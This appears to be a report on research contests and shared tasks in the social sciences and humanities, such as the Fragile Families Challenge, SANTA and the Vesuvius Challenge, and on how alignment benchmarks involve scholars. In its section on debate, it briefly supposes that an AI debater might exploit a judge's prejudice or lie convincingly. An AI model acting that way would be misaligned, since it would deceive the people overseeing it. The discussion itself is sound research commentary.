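- **Observe:** learn a behaviour that someone else is using, with a possible error in the behaviour or its payoff.
- **Exploit:** use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

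Each entry was a rule for choosing among these moves. Individuals had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Those with higher average payoffs had more offspring, who normally inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population during the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation.

The organisers received 104 entries and first ran them in pairs, then ran the ten best together under a range of conditions. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information. Across all the entries, strategies that did more of their learning by copying tended to score higher, even though innovating took no more time than observing. Spending too much time on either kind of learning hurt a strategy's score, because only the Exploit move produced a payoff.

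Copying worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Suppose that the average payoff is 10, and that a neighbour has tried three behaviours at random and now uses the best of them. The organisers drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. For that distribution, the expected best of three is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 18.3

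Someone who innovates gets 10 on average, while someone who copies the neighbour gets about 18 if nothing has changed and they make no mistake, because the neighbour has in effect filtered out the poor options. Somebody has to find the good options first, either by innovating or, in this simulation, by making a copying error that happens to introduce a new behaviour.

Most entries came from academics, and Rendell and colleagues say these came from a wide range of disciplines but don't give a count for each. The winners were two graduate students at Queen's University in Canada, Daniel Cownden in mathematics and Timothy Lillicrap in neuroscience. The organisers made them co-authors of the paper in *Science*, which probably matters more to a student than most prizes. Cownden, at least, kept in touch with the field. Miu thanks him in her thesis, *Understanding Human Culture* (2017), alongside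 members of the University of St Andrews laboratory that had run the contest.

The organisers kept the simulation simple, partly to attract more people, so the individuals in it couldn't recognise one another. This ruled out strategies based on prestige, in which people copy those whom others respect. Prestige was already a topic in research on culture, but an anthropologist who had spent years studying it could not use that work in the contest. The finding about copying therefore applies to learning from whoever happens to be nearby, and the simulation provides no evidence about choosing whom to copy.

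A second Social Learning Strategies Tournament allowed individuals to improve a behaviour gradually. In simulations based on it, Miu found that such improvement can sharply reduce the variety of behaviours in a population. She then found the same effect in programming contests run by the software company MathWorks, where entrants who copied and adjusted one another's solutions ended up with very similar ones. This is the kind of narrowing described in the previous section, but within a single contest. Miu also found that the more successful entrants explored more than the others. In an online experiment, larger groups made more progress, but smaller groups could slow the convergence. An organiser who lets entrants see one another's work might therefore do better to divide them into several groups at first.

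### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge was closer to an ordinary machine-learning benchmark. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the common task method to test how well anyone could predict what would happen to a family.

They took their data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Sociologists and other researchers had already used it for years. Entrants received thousands of variables about each family, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict those the organisers had held back. There were six outcomes:

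- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

In all, 160 teams built models. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a later paper on measuring predictions, notes that some teams started from theory and earlier research, while others started with as many variables as possible. Entrants could therefore use social theory if they could turn it into numbers.

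The organisers scored predictions with R-squared (*R*²), which compares them with simply guessing the average for everyone:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means that the squared error fell by 20%. The typical error falls by less, because it is the square root of that quantity:

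1 − √0.8 ≈ 11%

An *R*² of 0.05 reduces the typical error by only about 2.5%. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize would score about 0.33 on the same scale, if guessing each film's average rating counts as zero. The most complex models of people's lives were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model with a handful of variables.

A low *R*² can hide some useful information, especially about rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rates in the training data as 23% for job training, 21% for losing a job and 6% for eviction, and argues that such differences make *R*² hard to compare across outcomes. Suppose that a model picks out 20 families in every 100, four of whom are evicted, and that only two of the other 80 are. The model has found a group with eight times the risk of the rest. If it gives each family the correct risk for its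 group, the average squared error is

(20 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.025 × 0.975) / 100 ≈ 0.0515

Giving every family a risk of 6% produces an error of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, so

*R*² = 1 − 0.0515 / 0.0564 ≈ 0.09

This model might be very useful to a charity that advises families at risk of eviction. But it would be a poor basis for deciding about any one family, because 16 of the 20 families it picks out are not evicted.

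### Why weak predictions were still a finding

If one team fails to predict evictions, it may just have chosen a bad method, but that explanation is less likely when 160 teams fail using different methods on the same data. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were trying to predict and only weakly on the technique, so a better model would probably not have helped much. They conclude that there are practical limits to predicting such outcomes in some settings. Governments sometimes use predictions about people to decide whom to help or investigate. For these decisions, a simple model may do nearly as well as a complex one and be much easier to check.

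The conclusion applies only to this kind of data. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, particularly with thousands of variables for each, and a much larger dataset might have allowed better predictions. The models also could not use anything that happened after the child turned nine.

Researchers also disagree about what the result means for sociology. Salganik and colleagues write that, if prediction is the test of understanding, our understanding of how children's lives develop is "actually quite poor". They also set out the opposing argument, that understanding can come from careful description or from identifying causes. That argument seems right about causes, since doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer even though they can't say which smokers will get it. But the result is still a problem for any theory meant to explain why particular families do well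 or badly.

After the contest, some of the organisers used in-depth interviews, a method that could not have won it. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 carefully chosen families from the long-running study to find out why their lives were so hard to predict. The team included Salganik and several other sociologists. Unlike the linguists in speech recognition, these sociologists could treat the errors as a new research question, and they answered it with a method from their own discipline. That probably depended on having sociologists in charge, because an organiser interested only in accuracy would have had little reason to pay for interviews.

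### The Strengthening Democracy Challenge

Many social scientists want to change something rather than predict it. For example, a theory about why supporters of rival parties dislike one another might suggest a way to reduce their hostility. Organisers can try out each proposal on people, since no hidden test set contains the right answer.

In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, organisers led from Stanford University asked academics and practitioners for short online exercises that would reduce Americans' hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or support for political violence. They chose 25 of the 252 submissions, tested them in a single randomised trial with about 32,000 Americans and reported the results in *Science* in 2024.

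In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each person to see one of the exercises or to join a control group that sees none. Everyone then answers the same questions, and an exercise's score is the difference between its group's average answer and the control group's. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be alike in other ways, so a large difference is probably due to the exercise. Researchers can score entries as different as a video, a quiz and a personal story on the same scale, and entrants don't need to know how to program.

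Of the 25 exercises, 23 reduced hostility towards the other party. The most effective featured sympathetic people with different political views or emphasised an identity that both sides shared. Far fewer exercises reduced support for undemocratic practices. The most effective of these corrected mistaken beliefs about the other party's views or showed what can happen when a democracy collapses. Hostility towards opponents and weak commitment to democratic rules therefore seem to be partly separate problems. A contest that scored only hostility would not have revealed this, and might have favoured exercises that did little to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

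### What a trial can and cannot rank

Trials are much less precise than the leaderboards in earlier sections. Suppose that people rate the other party from 0 to 100, that their answers have a standard deviation of 25, and that 1,000 people see each exercise and another 1,000 see none. The standard error of an exercise's effect is

25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points

so the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 points either way. This trial would probably detect an effect of four points, but it could not tell which of two exercises was better if their effects differed by one point. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

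Testing many entries at once causes another problem. If 25 exercises did nothing at all and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance would be

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

Organisers can reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold. They should also expect the winner to look better than it is. If all 25 exercises had a true effect of three points, luck would typically make the best one appear to have an effect of about 4.5, so organisers should retest the top few on new people before announcing a winner. Reporting a group of leading entries would also be more honest than ranking them in a strict order.

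Effects measured straight after an exercise may not last, either. The warmth someone feels after watching a moving video about a political opponent may fade within minutes. When the trial's organisers questioned people again about two weeks later, some effects had persisted but were weaker. Two weeks is still short compared with an election campaign, and a questionnaire can't show whether people behave differently.

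The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested only about one in ten submissions in its trial, because each one needed its own group of participants. Experts first picked the ideas they thought promising, so an unusual theory could have been rejected without any test. Organisers could reserve a few places for entries chosen by lottery, which would also show whether the experts had chosen well. A later section covers how a trial might work in an alignment contest.

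### Do social scientists prefer some kinds of entry?

| Contest | What people submitted | How entries were scored | Who entered | What lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axelrod's tournaments | A strategy for a game | Points against all the other entries | Social scientists in 10 of 14 entries, then in at least 8 of 62 | Research on the evolution of cooperation; a public library of strategies |
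| Social Learning Strategies Tournament | A rule for when to copy | Share of a simulated population | Mostly academics, from many disciplines | A second tournament |
| Fragile Families Challenge | Predictions of six outcomes | *R*² on hidden outcomes | 160 teams, some guided by theory and some by data | Interviews about why prediction failed |
| Strengthening Democracy Challenge | A short online exercise | Average effect in a randomised trial | Academics and practitioners | 25 exercises tested in the same way |

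These contests are consistent with the idea that social scientists enter most readily when they can submit a strategy, a theory or an intervention, but they don't establish it. Among them, only Axelrod's entry list has usable counts by discipline, and it shows that personal invitations brought in far more social scientists than an open call. The Fragile Families Challenge asked only for predictions, yet some of its teams began with social theory. To test the idea properly, organisers would have to let people enter the same problem either with predictions or with a strategy, theory or intervention, invite the same people to each, and count who takes part.

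The organisers' disciplines may have mattered more than the kind of entry. The organisers knew which questions their colleagues cared about, and could reach them through personal contacts and journals they already read. They could also follow up a surprising result in ways their field respected. If so, writing tasks would be a more important role for social scientists than solving them. But it could also mean that the contests mainly attracted people who already agreed with the organisers about what was worth studying, as Axelrod's first round did.

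All four contests also required entries that could be expressed as numbers. A sociologist could enter a prediction that a family would be evicted, but not an account of what the eviction meant to the family. Many humanities scholars mainly produce accounts of that kind, and two good accounts of the same events may disagree.

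## Shared tasks for the humanities, where readers may rightly disagree

A leaderboard needs an agreed answer. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, a family had either faced eviction or not. But two literary scholars can disagree about whether a novel's narrator is lying, and both may be able to defend their views from the text. Explaining why both readings are reasonable may be the most valuable thing either of them publishes. If a contest's organisers put one reading in the answer key, they count the other as a mistake, but if they drop every disputed passage, they remove the work that literary scholars do best.

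### Competing to write the instructions

The SANTA shared task (Systematic Analysis of Narrative levels Through Annotation) avoided this problem by having teams submit annotation guidelines, which are written instructions for marking a particular feature in any text. The organisers, Evelyn Gius, Nils Reiter (not Ehud Reiter, who proposed the first NLG contest) and Marcus Willand, work in the digital humanities, which use computers to study texts and culture. In *A Shared Task for the Digital Humanities* (2019), they call SANTA the first shared task whose main goal was to develop such guidelines.

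Narrative levels are stories within stories. In *Frankenstein*, one of 17 texts the teams could practise on, an explorer writes letters to his sister. Victor Frankenstein tells the explorer his life story, and within that story the creature tells Frankenstein his own. An annotator has to mark where each story starts and stops.

This is hard because theorists disagree about what opens a new narrative level. Gérard Genette, who coined the term, required a new act of narration. By that definition, a dream stays on the same level if the same narrator describes it. Marie-Laure Ryan also recognises boundaries between fictional worlds, so a dream could count as a new level. The organisers let each team choose its own theory because they saw no way to pick the right one and expected an open choice to attract the experts they needed.

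SANTA's organizers planned to use the best guideline to annotate a large collection of texts, which would be the data for a second contest, between programs. Literary scholars could therefore define the concept without worrying about what a program could detect. Scott and Moore had feared that the input to a shared task would settle questions on which researchers still disagreed, but SANTA's entrants debated those questions before the second contest.

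### Who entered SANTA

Eight teams entered, and one withdrew its guideline after the workshop. The other seven had 16 members in total, 11 from literary studies or the digital humanities and five from language technology. No other contest in this report attracted such a high proportion of humanists.

It probably helped that entrants did not have to write any software, that the organisers announced the contest at a digital humanities conference, and that the *Journal of Cultural Analytics* published each guideline as an article with a signed review. Teaching was another attraction. Hammond (2020), in *Annotation Guideline No. 8*, recalls hearing about SANTA at the conference just after being given a class of 90 literature students who needed a group project.

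### How the teams judged one another

Each team used its own guideline to annotate eight texts it had not seen, including stories by Kafka and Chekhov. It then annotated the same texts with another team's guideline, and paid student assistants annotated them a third time. This tested whether the instructions made sense to people who hadn't written them. In September 2018 the teams met in Hamburg for three days and scored one another's guidelines on three criteria.

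| Criterion | One of the questions |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptual coverage | Is it clear how much of a theory the guideline includes? |
| Applicability | Could someone with no training in the theory use it? |
| Usefulness | Does applying it influence your interpretation of a text? |

Each criterion received four scores from 1 to 4. Two of the four scores for applicability were based on how closely the annotators agreed. Agreement therefore made up a sixth of the total, so it could not decide the contest on its own.

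| Guideline | Authors' field | Conceptual coverage | Applicability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V (overall winner) | Digital humanities and literary studies | 2nd | 2nd |
| IV | Literary studies | 1st | 7th |
| VIII | English literature | 7th | 1st |
| I | Natural language processing | 8th | Average |

Guideline V, by Florian Barth of Stuttgart University, also came first for usefulness. It defined its terms precisely and illustrated them with annotated passages. The revised version of Hammond's Guideline VIII, Hammond (2021) in *Annotation Guidelines for Narrative Levels*, is deliberately minimal. It offers a rule of thumb, based on the phrase "Let me tell you a story", for deciding whether a new level has begun. Guideline VIII produced the highest agreement of all and would have won a contest scored only on agreement, but the teams gave it below-average marks for use by experts. Gius and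 colleagues suggest that the teams found it too simple for the subject.

The organisers argue that the three criteria cancelled out each discipline's advantages. The rankings fit that claim, but eight teams are too few to establish it. Most of the judges knew literary theory, and Gius and colleagues suspect these judges may have penalised Guideline I for departing from it. Entrants also scored their rivals, although the teams' scores were fairly similar.

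Some literary scholars disliked seeing a complex evaluation reduced to numbers, but Reiter, Gius and Willand (2018) report in *Phase 1*, a post written just after the workshop, that the points matched the discussion very well. Teams that hadn't worked closely with a guideline had to guess how useful it would be, and some teams felt that the people applying their own guideline had misunderstood it. The organisers decided to use outside annotators with similar training in the next round.

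At least four teams continued their work. *Guidelines for Annotation of Narrative Structure*, the second version of one guideline, drops two categories. Kearns (2021), in *Annotation guidelines for narrative levels, time features, and subjective narration styles*, also revised an entry, as did Hammond, and the team behind Guideline IV published again in the same volume. That is good retention over three years, although the teams were still working on the same guidelines. The organisers had hoped to hold the contest between programs in 2021, but in 2022 Guhr, Reiter and colleagues, in *Shared Tasks in Computational Literary Studies*, described it as still in preparation.

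### What agreement measures

In literary studies, annotating a text usually means taking notes, and nobody expects two readers' notes to match. In language technology, several people annotate the same text separately, and researchers measure how well they agree, often using Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators.

Suppose that two readers each mark 30 of 100 passages as starting a new level, and that they agree on 80 passages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both marked 30% of passages at random, they would both mark a given passage 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both leave it unmarked 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%. Kappa shows how much of the remaining 42% the readers achieved:

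(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here 0.52 describes the readers' agreement better than 80% does, because they disagreed about half of the 40 passages that at least one of them marked. Both marked the same 20 passages, and each marked another 10 that the other didn't.

Kappa also depends on how common the feature is. If each reader had marked 50 passages and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

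SANTA used a more complicated measure called gamma, because its annotators also had to decide where each level started and ended. Two readers might both notice the creature's story but mark its start a sentence apart. Gamma treats that as a small disagreement and, like kappa, compares the total disagreement with what chance would produce.

### Why readers disagree

A low kappa doesn't show what went wrong, or whether anything did. Gius and Jacke (2017), in *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, examined passages that readers of short stories had annotated differently, and found four causes. They consider only one, ambiguity in the text itself, a legitimate reason to disagree. Organisers could look for the following signs.

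| Cause | Likely sign | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reader made a mistake | The reader changes the mark after rereading the passage | Correct it |
| The guideline is vague | Readers agree about what happens but not about which category fits | Rewrite the definition and try it on new texts |
| Readers differ on an earlier question | They disagree about who is speaking, for example, and so about the level | Discuss the earlier question first |
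| The text is ambiguous | Each reader has evidence that the others accept | Keep both readings |

Rewriting a definition can also hide an ambiguity. A new rule that dreams never count as a level will raise agreement, whether or not it suits a particular story. Organisers should therefore check which readings a revised guideline rules out, as well as whether kappa has improved.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr that includes a systematic check of this kind. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own. A label was probably a mistake if the person who gave it rejects their own explanation, but two conflicting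 labels are both worth keeping if the others accept the explanations for them.

One pair of sentences was "yeah i can believe that" and "I agree with what you said." Two people thought the second sentence followed from the first, and two thought it didn't necessarily follow. Both views seem reasonable, since people can find a claim believable without agreeing with it.

### Keeping every reader's label

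When readers disagree about a label, researchers usually settle it by majority vote or discussion. The perspectivist approach keeps every reader's label instead. Leonardelli and colleagues run Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of shared tasks based on this approach. Entrants can predict the distribution of readers' labels, each reader's label, or both.

For yes-or-no questions, LeWiDi scores a predicted division by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Suppose that six of ten readers think a passage starts a new level and four don't. One program predicts that everyone will say yes, and another predicts an even split:

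All yes: |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8

Even split: |0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.2

Lower is better, so the second program wins. If the organisers had scored against the majority's answer, the first would have received full marks.

The readers' shares are only estimates. If readers in general are evenly divided, a group of four will still be unanimous one time in eight, so an organiser needs many more than four readers for each difficult passage.

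In 2025, individual readers proved hard to predict. The best program was wrong about individuals' judgements of irony 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Programs did better on the sentence pairs from VariErr, where the best one cut the error from 34.5% to 12.4%. The three leading teams there all used the readers' written explanations, which suggests that reasons are worth collecting. But that dataset had only four readers, each of whom had labelled many examples, and every reader in LeWiDi's tests had also appeared in the training data.

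LeWiDi preserves readers' disagreements but has not given humanists a larger role. In 2025, the readers still took part as labellers. Fifteen teams submitted predictions that year, and all nine that described their methods had used machine learning.

### Does this make any answer acceptable?

If organisers keep every label, a careless guess could count as much as a considered reading. Gius and Jacke, who share part of this concern, accept that a text can have several meanings, but not that it can mean anything at all. They propose examining the reasons for a disagreement before accepting it, and VariErr's second round shows that people can do this for hundreds of examples.

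Scoring against a distribution is not lenient either, since a program that always predicts an even split gets a poor score of 1.0 whenever the readers are unanimous.

A more serious difficulty is that a distribution shows how many people hold a reading, not how good the reading is. If nine readers miss an irony that a tenth can demonstrate from the text, the winning program will be the one that predicts that most people miss it. This scoring is useful for studying audiences, but it doesn't reward the tenth reader's skill. Organisers who want to reward good interpretation need judges who assess the reasons given for each reading.

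### The Vesuvius Challenge

Organisers can also choose a part of a humanities problem that has a right answer. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that fall apart when opened. Scholars may disagree about what a scroll means, but there is a right answer about which letters are written on it.

Brent Seales, a professor at the University of Kentucky, developed a way to read the scrolls without opening them. Researchers scan a scroll with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet through the scan, flatten it on a computer, and use machine learning to find the faint ink. In 2023 Seales and two co-founders opened the scans and software to the public as the Vesuvius Challenge.

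| Year | Main target | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Four passages of 140 characters, each at least 85% legible | A team of three won $700,000 |
| 2024 | At least 90% of four scrolls | Nobody had managed it by June 2026 |
| 2026 | Another complete scroll, using at most eight hours of human input | $1 million prize open until 25 June 2027 |

The organisers had no hidden answer key, because nobody had read these texts for nearly 2,000 years. Live Science's *Scroll charred in Mount Vesuvius eruption partially deciphered, earning researchers $700,000 prize* explains that the judges compared different teams' images and tried to reproduce entrants' results using their code. Papyrologists, who study such texts, judged whether the marks were legible Greek. According to CNN, one scholar who helped to certify the first word had no part in finding it.

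The winners were newcomers to papyrology. Archaeology Wiki describes Luke Farritor as a 21-year-old college student and SpaceX intern, and Youssef Nader as a PhD student in Berlin. Together with Julian Schilliger, they recovered more than 2,000 characters, well over the 560 that the prize required. The text is about pleasure, and scholars attribute it to the philosopher Philodemus. A sharper scan later showed the ink directly and matched their reading, which is strong evidence that the software had found real letters.

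In June 2026, the project announced the first complete reading of a rolled scroll. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) explains that "complete" means all that survives of the scroll. Earlier attempts to open it had destroyed its outer layers, so the team recovered only the lower parts of about 22 columns, with gaps. The evening before the announcement, the team also unwrapped about 140 columns of the scroll from the 2023 prize, as Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* reports.

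The project's own research team did this work, but most of its members were former contestants whom the organisers recruited after they won prizes. Although the organisers don't give numbers, hiring successful entrants seems to have kept newcomers more effectively than the lensing contests did. Some of the research is now automated. Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* describes four AI agents working around the clock to improve ink detection. The new prize's eight-hour limit reflects the same move towards automation, because hundreds of scrolls remain and people can't trace each one by hand.

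### What changed for papyrologists

Machine learning displaced linguists in speech recognition, where a computer can calculate the word error rate without them. The Vesuvius Challenge, however, needed papyrologists to judge whether an entry had succeeded, and the results gave them more to study.

The complete scroll is a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. The team also found the title of another scroll, *On Gods, Book 8*, by Philodemus. According to the University of Kentucky, the title established for the first time that *On Gods* had several books. Scholars can now sometimes learn what a scroll contains before anyone has read the main text, and this could help them decide which scrolls to read first.

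Even these readings involve some judgement. In the published title, three letters of Philodemus's name are in brackets, which mark lost letters that an editor has restored, and two others have dots under them to show that they are uncertain. Papyrologists already have a way to publish their doubts along with a reading, and a plain answer key would leave those doubts out.

The contest left interpretation to the papyrologists. According to one passage, we will fail to grasp what we seek if we depart from "our own nature". The papyrologist Vergara told the University of Kentucky that this phrase appears to mean human reason and an inborn tendency towards goodness. No prize depended on that interpretation, and other scholars can now read the passage and disagree.

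## What alignment benchmarks have asked of social scientists and humanists so far

The Vesuvius Challenge needed papyrologists because few other people could tell whether an entrant had found legible Greek. Some AI researchers have similarly argued for bringing social scientists into alignment, because the work depends on how people make judgements and most AI researchers have no training in studying that. The best-known version of this argument is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI.

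### The 2019 argument

Irving and Askell started from a common approach to alignment. Developers ask people many questions about which actions or answers are better, train a model on the replies, and use that model to guide an AI system. This works only if people give good answers, but they may be biased, lack relevant knowledge, or answer differently when a question is reworded.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now choose better without having known anything about passports. But Irving and Askell expected debate to magnify a judge's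 weaknesses as well as strengths. A prejudiced judge might reward whichever system exploited the prejudice.

AI systems in 2019 couldn't argue well enough to test this, so the paper proposed experiments in which people played every part. Social scientists would design them and find out whether researchers can identify good judges, whether skill at judging carries over between subjects, and whether training improves it. One difficulty was that people may be bad at lying, so an honest debater could win for that reason alone. That result would not apply to an AI system that lied well.

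Irving and Askell were therefore asking mainly for task authors. They expected the judging itself to need perhaps tens of thousands of other people.

When the paper came out, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers, and that they were meeting regularly with scholars from a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences. Few such jobs seem to have followed, and they mostly suited people who could run experiments and program. Askell, a philosopher by training, stayed in the field. In 2021 she was the first author of a paper on training a general-purpose assistant, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists as one of four papers that helped define technical alignment research.

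Alignment researchers now often write about society. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identified 497 papers on alignment and found that 291 of them (59%) addressed social aspects. This is a count of the papers' subjects, so it doesn't show how many of them involved social scientists.

### Who did what in eight efforts

Author lists and descriptions of methods are better evidence of who took part. The eight efforts covered here include well-known attempts to collect or test human values, a broad academic exam for comparison, and two 2026 projects on the social sciences and humanities. They aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

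ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tested whether language models agreed with common moral judgements. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. PRISM (2024), led by Hannah Rose Kirk at the University of Oxford, recorded the conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, and how those people rated the models' replies.

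Three more benchmarks date from 2025. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions across academic subjects. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on how well they support areas of life such as health, relationships and faith. *MoReBench* tests how models reason about moral dilemmas.

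The two from 2026 are *BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues), which describes a collection of French datasets, and *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues), which describes a method of training models for the humanities and social sciences.

| Effort | Who wrote the task | Who supplied answers or criteria | Who or what judged | Who or what entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Machine-learning researchers; online workers wrote many of the scenarios | Online workers | Automatic scoring | Language models |
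| Democratic Inputs | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI chose the winners | Teams that included social scientists and lawyers |
| PRISM | A team that included social data scientists; participants chose what to discuss | The public | The same participants | Language models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 specialists | The same specialists | A language model, using the answer key | Language models |
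| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Three organisations, using existing tests and model-written questions | Existing answer keys and a new rubric | Language models playing experts | Language models |
| MoReBench | Mostly earlier datasets and model-written scenarios | 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy | A language model, which experts checked on a sample | Language models |
| BenCSSmark | Working social scientists | Social scientists and research assistants | No contest yet | Nobody yet |
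| BridgeAlign | AI researchers, using web text | "Expert-crafted" criteria | Language models and human raters | Language models |

Few of the labellers were scholars. ETHICS relied on online workers and PRISM on members of the public. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can reflect the views of online communities, had "expert annotators", but the qualifications it lists are proficiency in English and familiarity with internet culture. That may have been the right expertise for judging material from Reddit, but asking for it doesn't bring social scientists or humanists into the research.

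BridgeAlign has the same problem, although it covers 14 subjects in the humanities and social sciences. Peng and colleagues come from three Chinese universities and the AI teams of Alibaba and Ant Group. Their criteria include "thematic depth" and "literary diversity", and 20 people rated more than 400 documents to check them. The description of this check reports how well the ratings agreed with a language model's, but it doesn't give the raters' fields, so they may not have included any literary scholars.

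The Flourishing AI Benchmark, by Hilliard and colleagues, took most of its definition of flourishing from social scientists in a research programme at Harvard. But many of its questions came from language models or existing tests, and its judges were language models told to act as, for example, financial professionals. About 22% of the questions were from existing tests of anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine. A model could answer all of those correctly and still give poor advice to someone frightened about an illness.

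Humanity's Last Exam attracted specialists with an open call that offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. A classicist, for example, could contribute a question asking for a translation of an ancient inscription. Only about 9% of the 2,500 questions were on the humanities and social sciences, compared with about 41% on mathematics. Every question needed a definite answer that a computer could check, which favoured mathematicians and excluded most interpretive work.

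### What the philosophers did for MoReBench

The philosophers working on *MoReBench* had much more influence over the score. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has made as a sign of affection. A criterion might reward an answer for considering the friend's feelings. The philosopher who wrote each criterion gave it a weight between −3 and +3, and another expert reviewed it and could change it.

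Two of the experts also independently decided whether three models' answers to 100 dilemmas met each criterion, and they agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The organisers used these decisions to choose an automatic judge.

Eleven experts also acted as solvers, but only to test the scoring. Six wrote deliberately good, average and poor answers to 30 dilemmas. The other five wrote good answers that argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good answers received almost the same average score, which suggests that the criteria reward good reasoning rather than a particular verdict. ETHICS had mostly avoided disputed verdicts by keeping cases on which people agreed.

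The philosophers had less control over which dilemmas to include. They could decline a scenario they thought harmful, but most scenarios came from earlier datasets or from language models adapting published cases. A philosopher who thought short dilemmas were a poor way to study morality had little opportunity to change the format.

### BenCSSmark: datasets from working social scientists

BenCSSmark comes closest to giving social scientists control of the task. It is part of Pantagruel, a French project to build language models. Chatelain and colleagues write that the project's social scientists joined to contribute tasks from their own disciplines, not to audit the models for bias or study their effects on society.

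The collection has 27 datasets, all in French and from ongoing or published research. One task is to find promises of reform among 28,215 sentences from party programmes. Another is to decide whether newspaper articles present taxation as an unfair burden on the wealthy, and a third is to identify when radio commentators are making political forecasts.

In 13 of the datasets, a single expert assigned all the labels. This is common in the social sciences, where a researcher may spend months developing a category and then apply it themselves. It preserves the expert's knowledge but makes the scores harder to interpret. If a second expert would agree with the first on 85% of the paragraphs, a program that reproduced the second expert's labels would score 85%, and nobody could tell from the score whether the other 15% were mistakes or reasonable differences of opinion. Five other datasets avoid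 this problem by keeping each person's labels, as perspectivist researchers recommend.

Chatelain and colleagues offer three explanations for the scarcity of such benchmarks:

- Social scientists have not traditionally used benchmarks to build on one another's work, so they rarely put their datasets into a common format or a shared archive.
- Language researchers who study social questions concentrate on a few tasks with commercial uses, such as detecting hate speech, because those attract funding.
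- Social scientists often need categories made for one question. Annina Claesson, who studied messages to French politicians, wanted to separate abuse from criticism and to identify support. No existing tool could do this, so she built her own.

The need for special categories is probably the hardest obstacle to remove because it reflects how these disciplines work. If Claesson had adopted a standard hate-speech category, her data would have been easier to reuse but less useful for her own question. Readers also couldn't tell from an average score across all 27 tasks which ones a model does badly. Chatelain and colleagues suggest describing each dataset by period, discipline and type of task, so that people can select the relevant ones instead of relying on a single average.

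BenCSSmark is closed for now because newspapers own some of the texts and others may contain personal information, so outside teams can't download it and compete. It also tests usefulness for social science more than alignment. A model could find every promise in a party programme and still give terrible advice to the worried parent in the earlier example. The datasets most relevant to alignment are those that keep people's disagreements and those that separate criticism from abuse.

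### Evaluation as a problem of measurement

Social scientists also have methods for measuring concepts that people define differently, such as democracy or political ideology. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that AI evaluators need these methods because they face the same problem. The paper separates the debate about what a concept means from the debate about how to measure it, using text that demeans social groups as an example.

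| Stage | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Contested concept | Text that demeans people because of the group they belong to |
| Definition | Text about women, people over 40 or people with disabilities that, for instance, likens them to animals, objects or diseases |
| Instrument | Written guidelines with examples, and trained people who count each kind of comparison |
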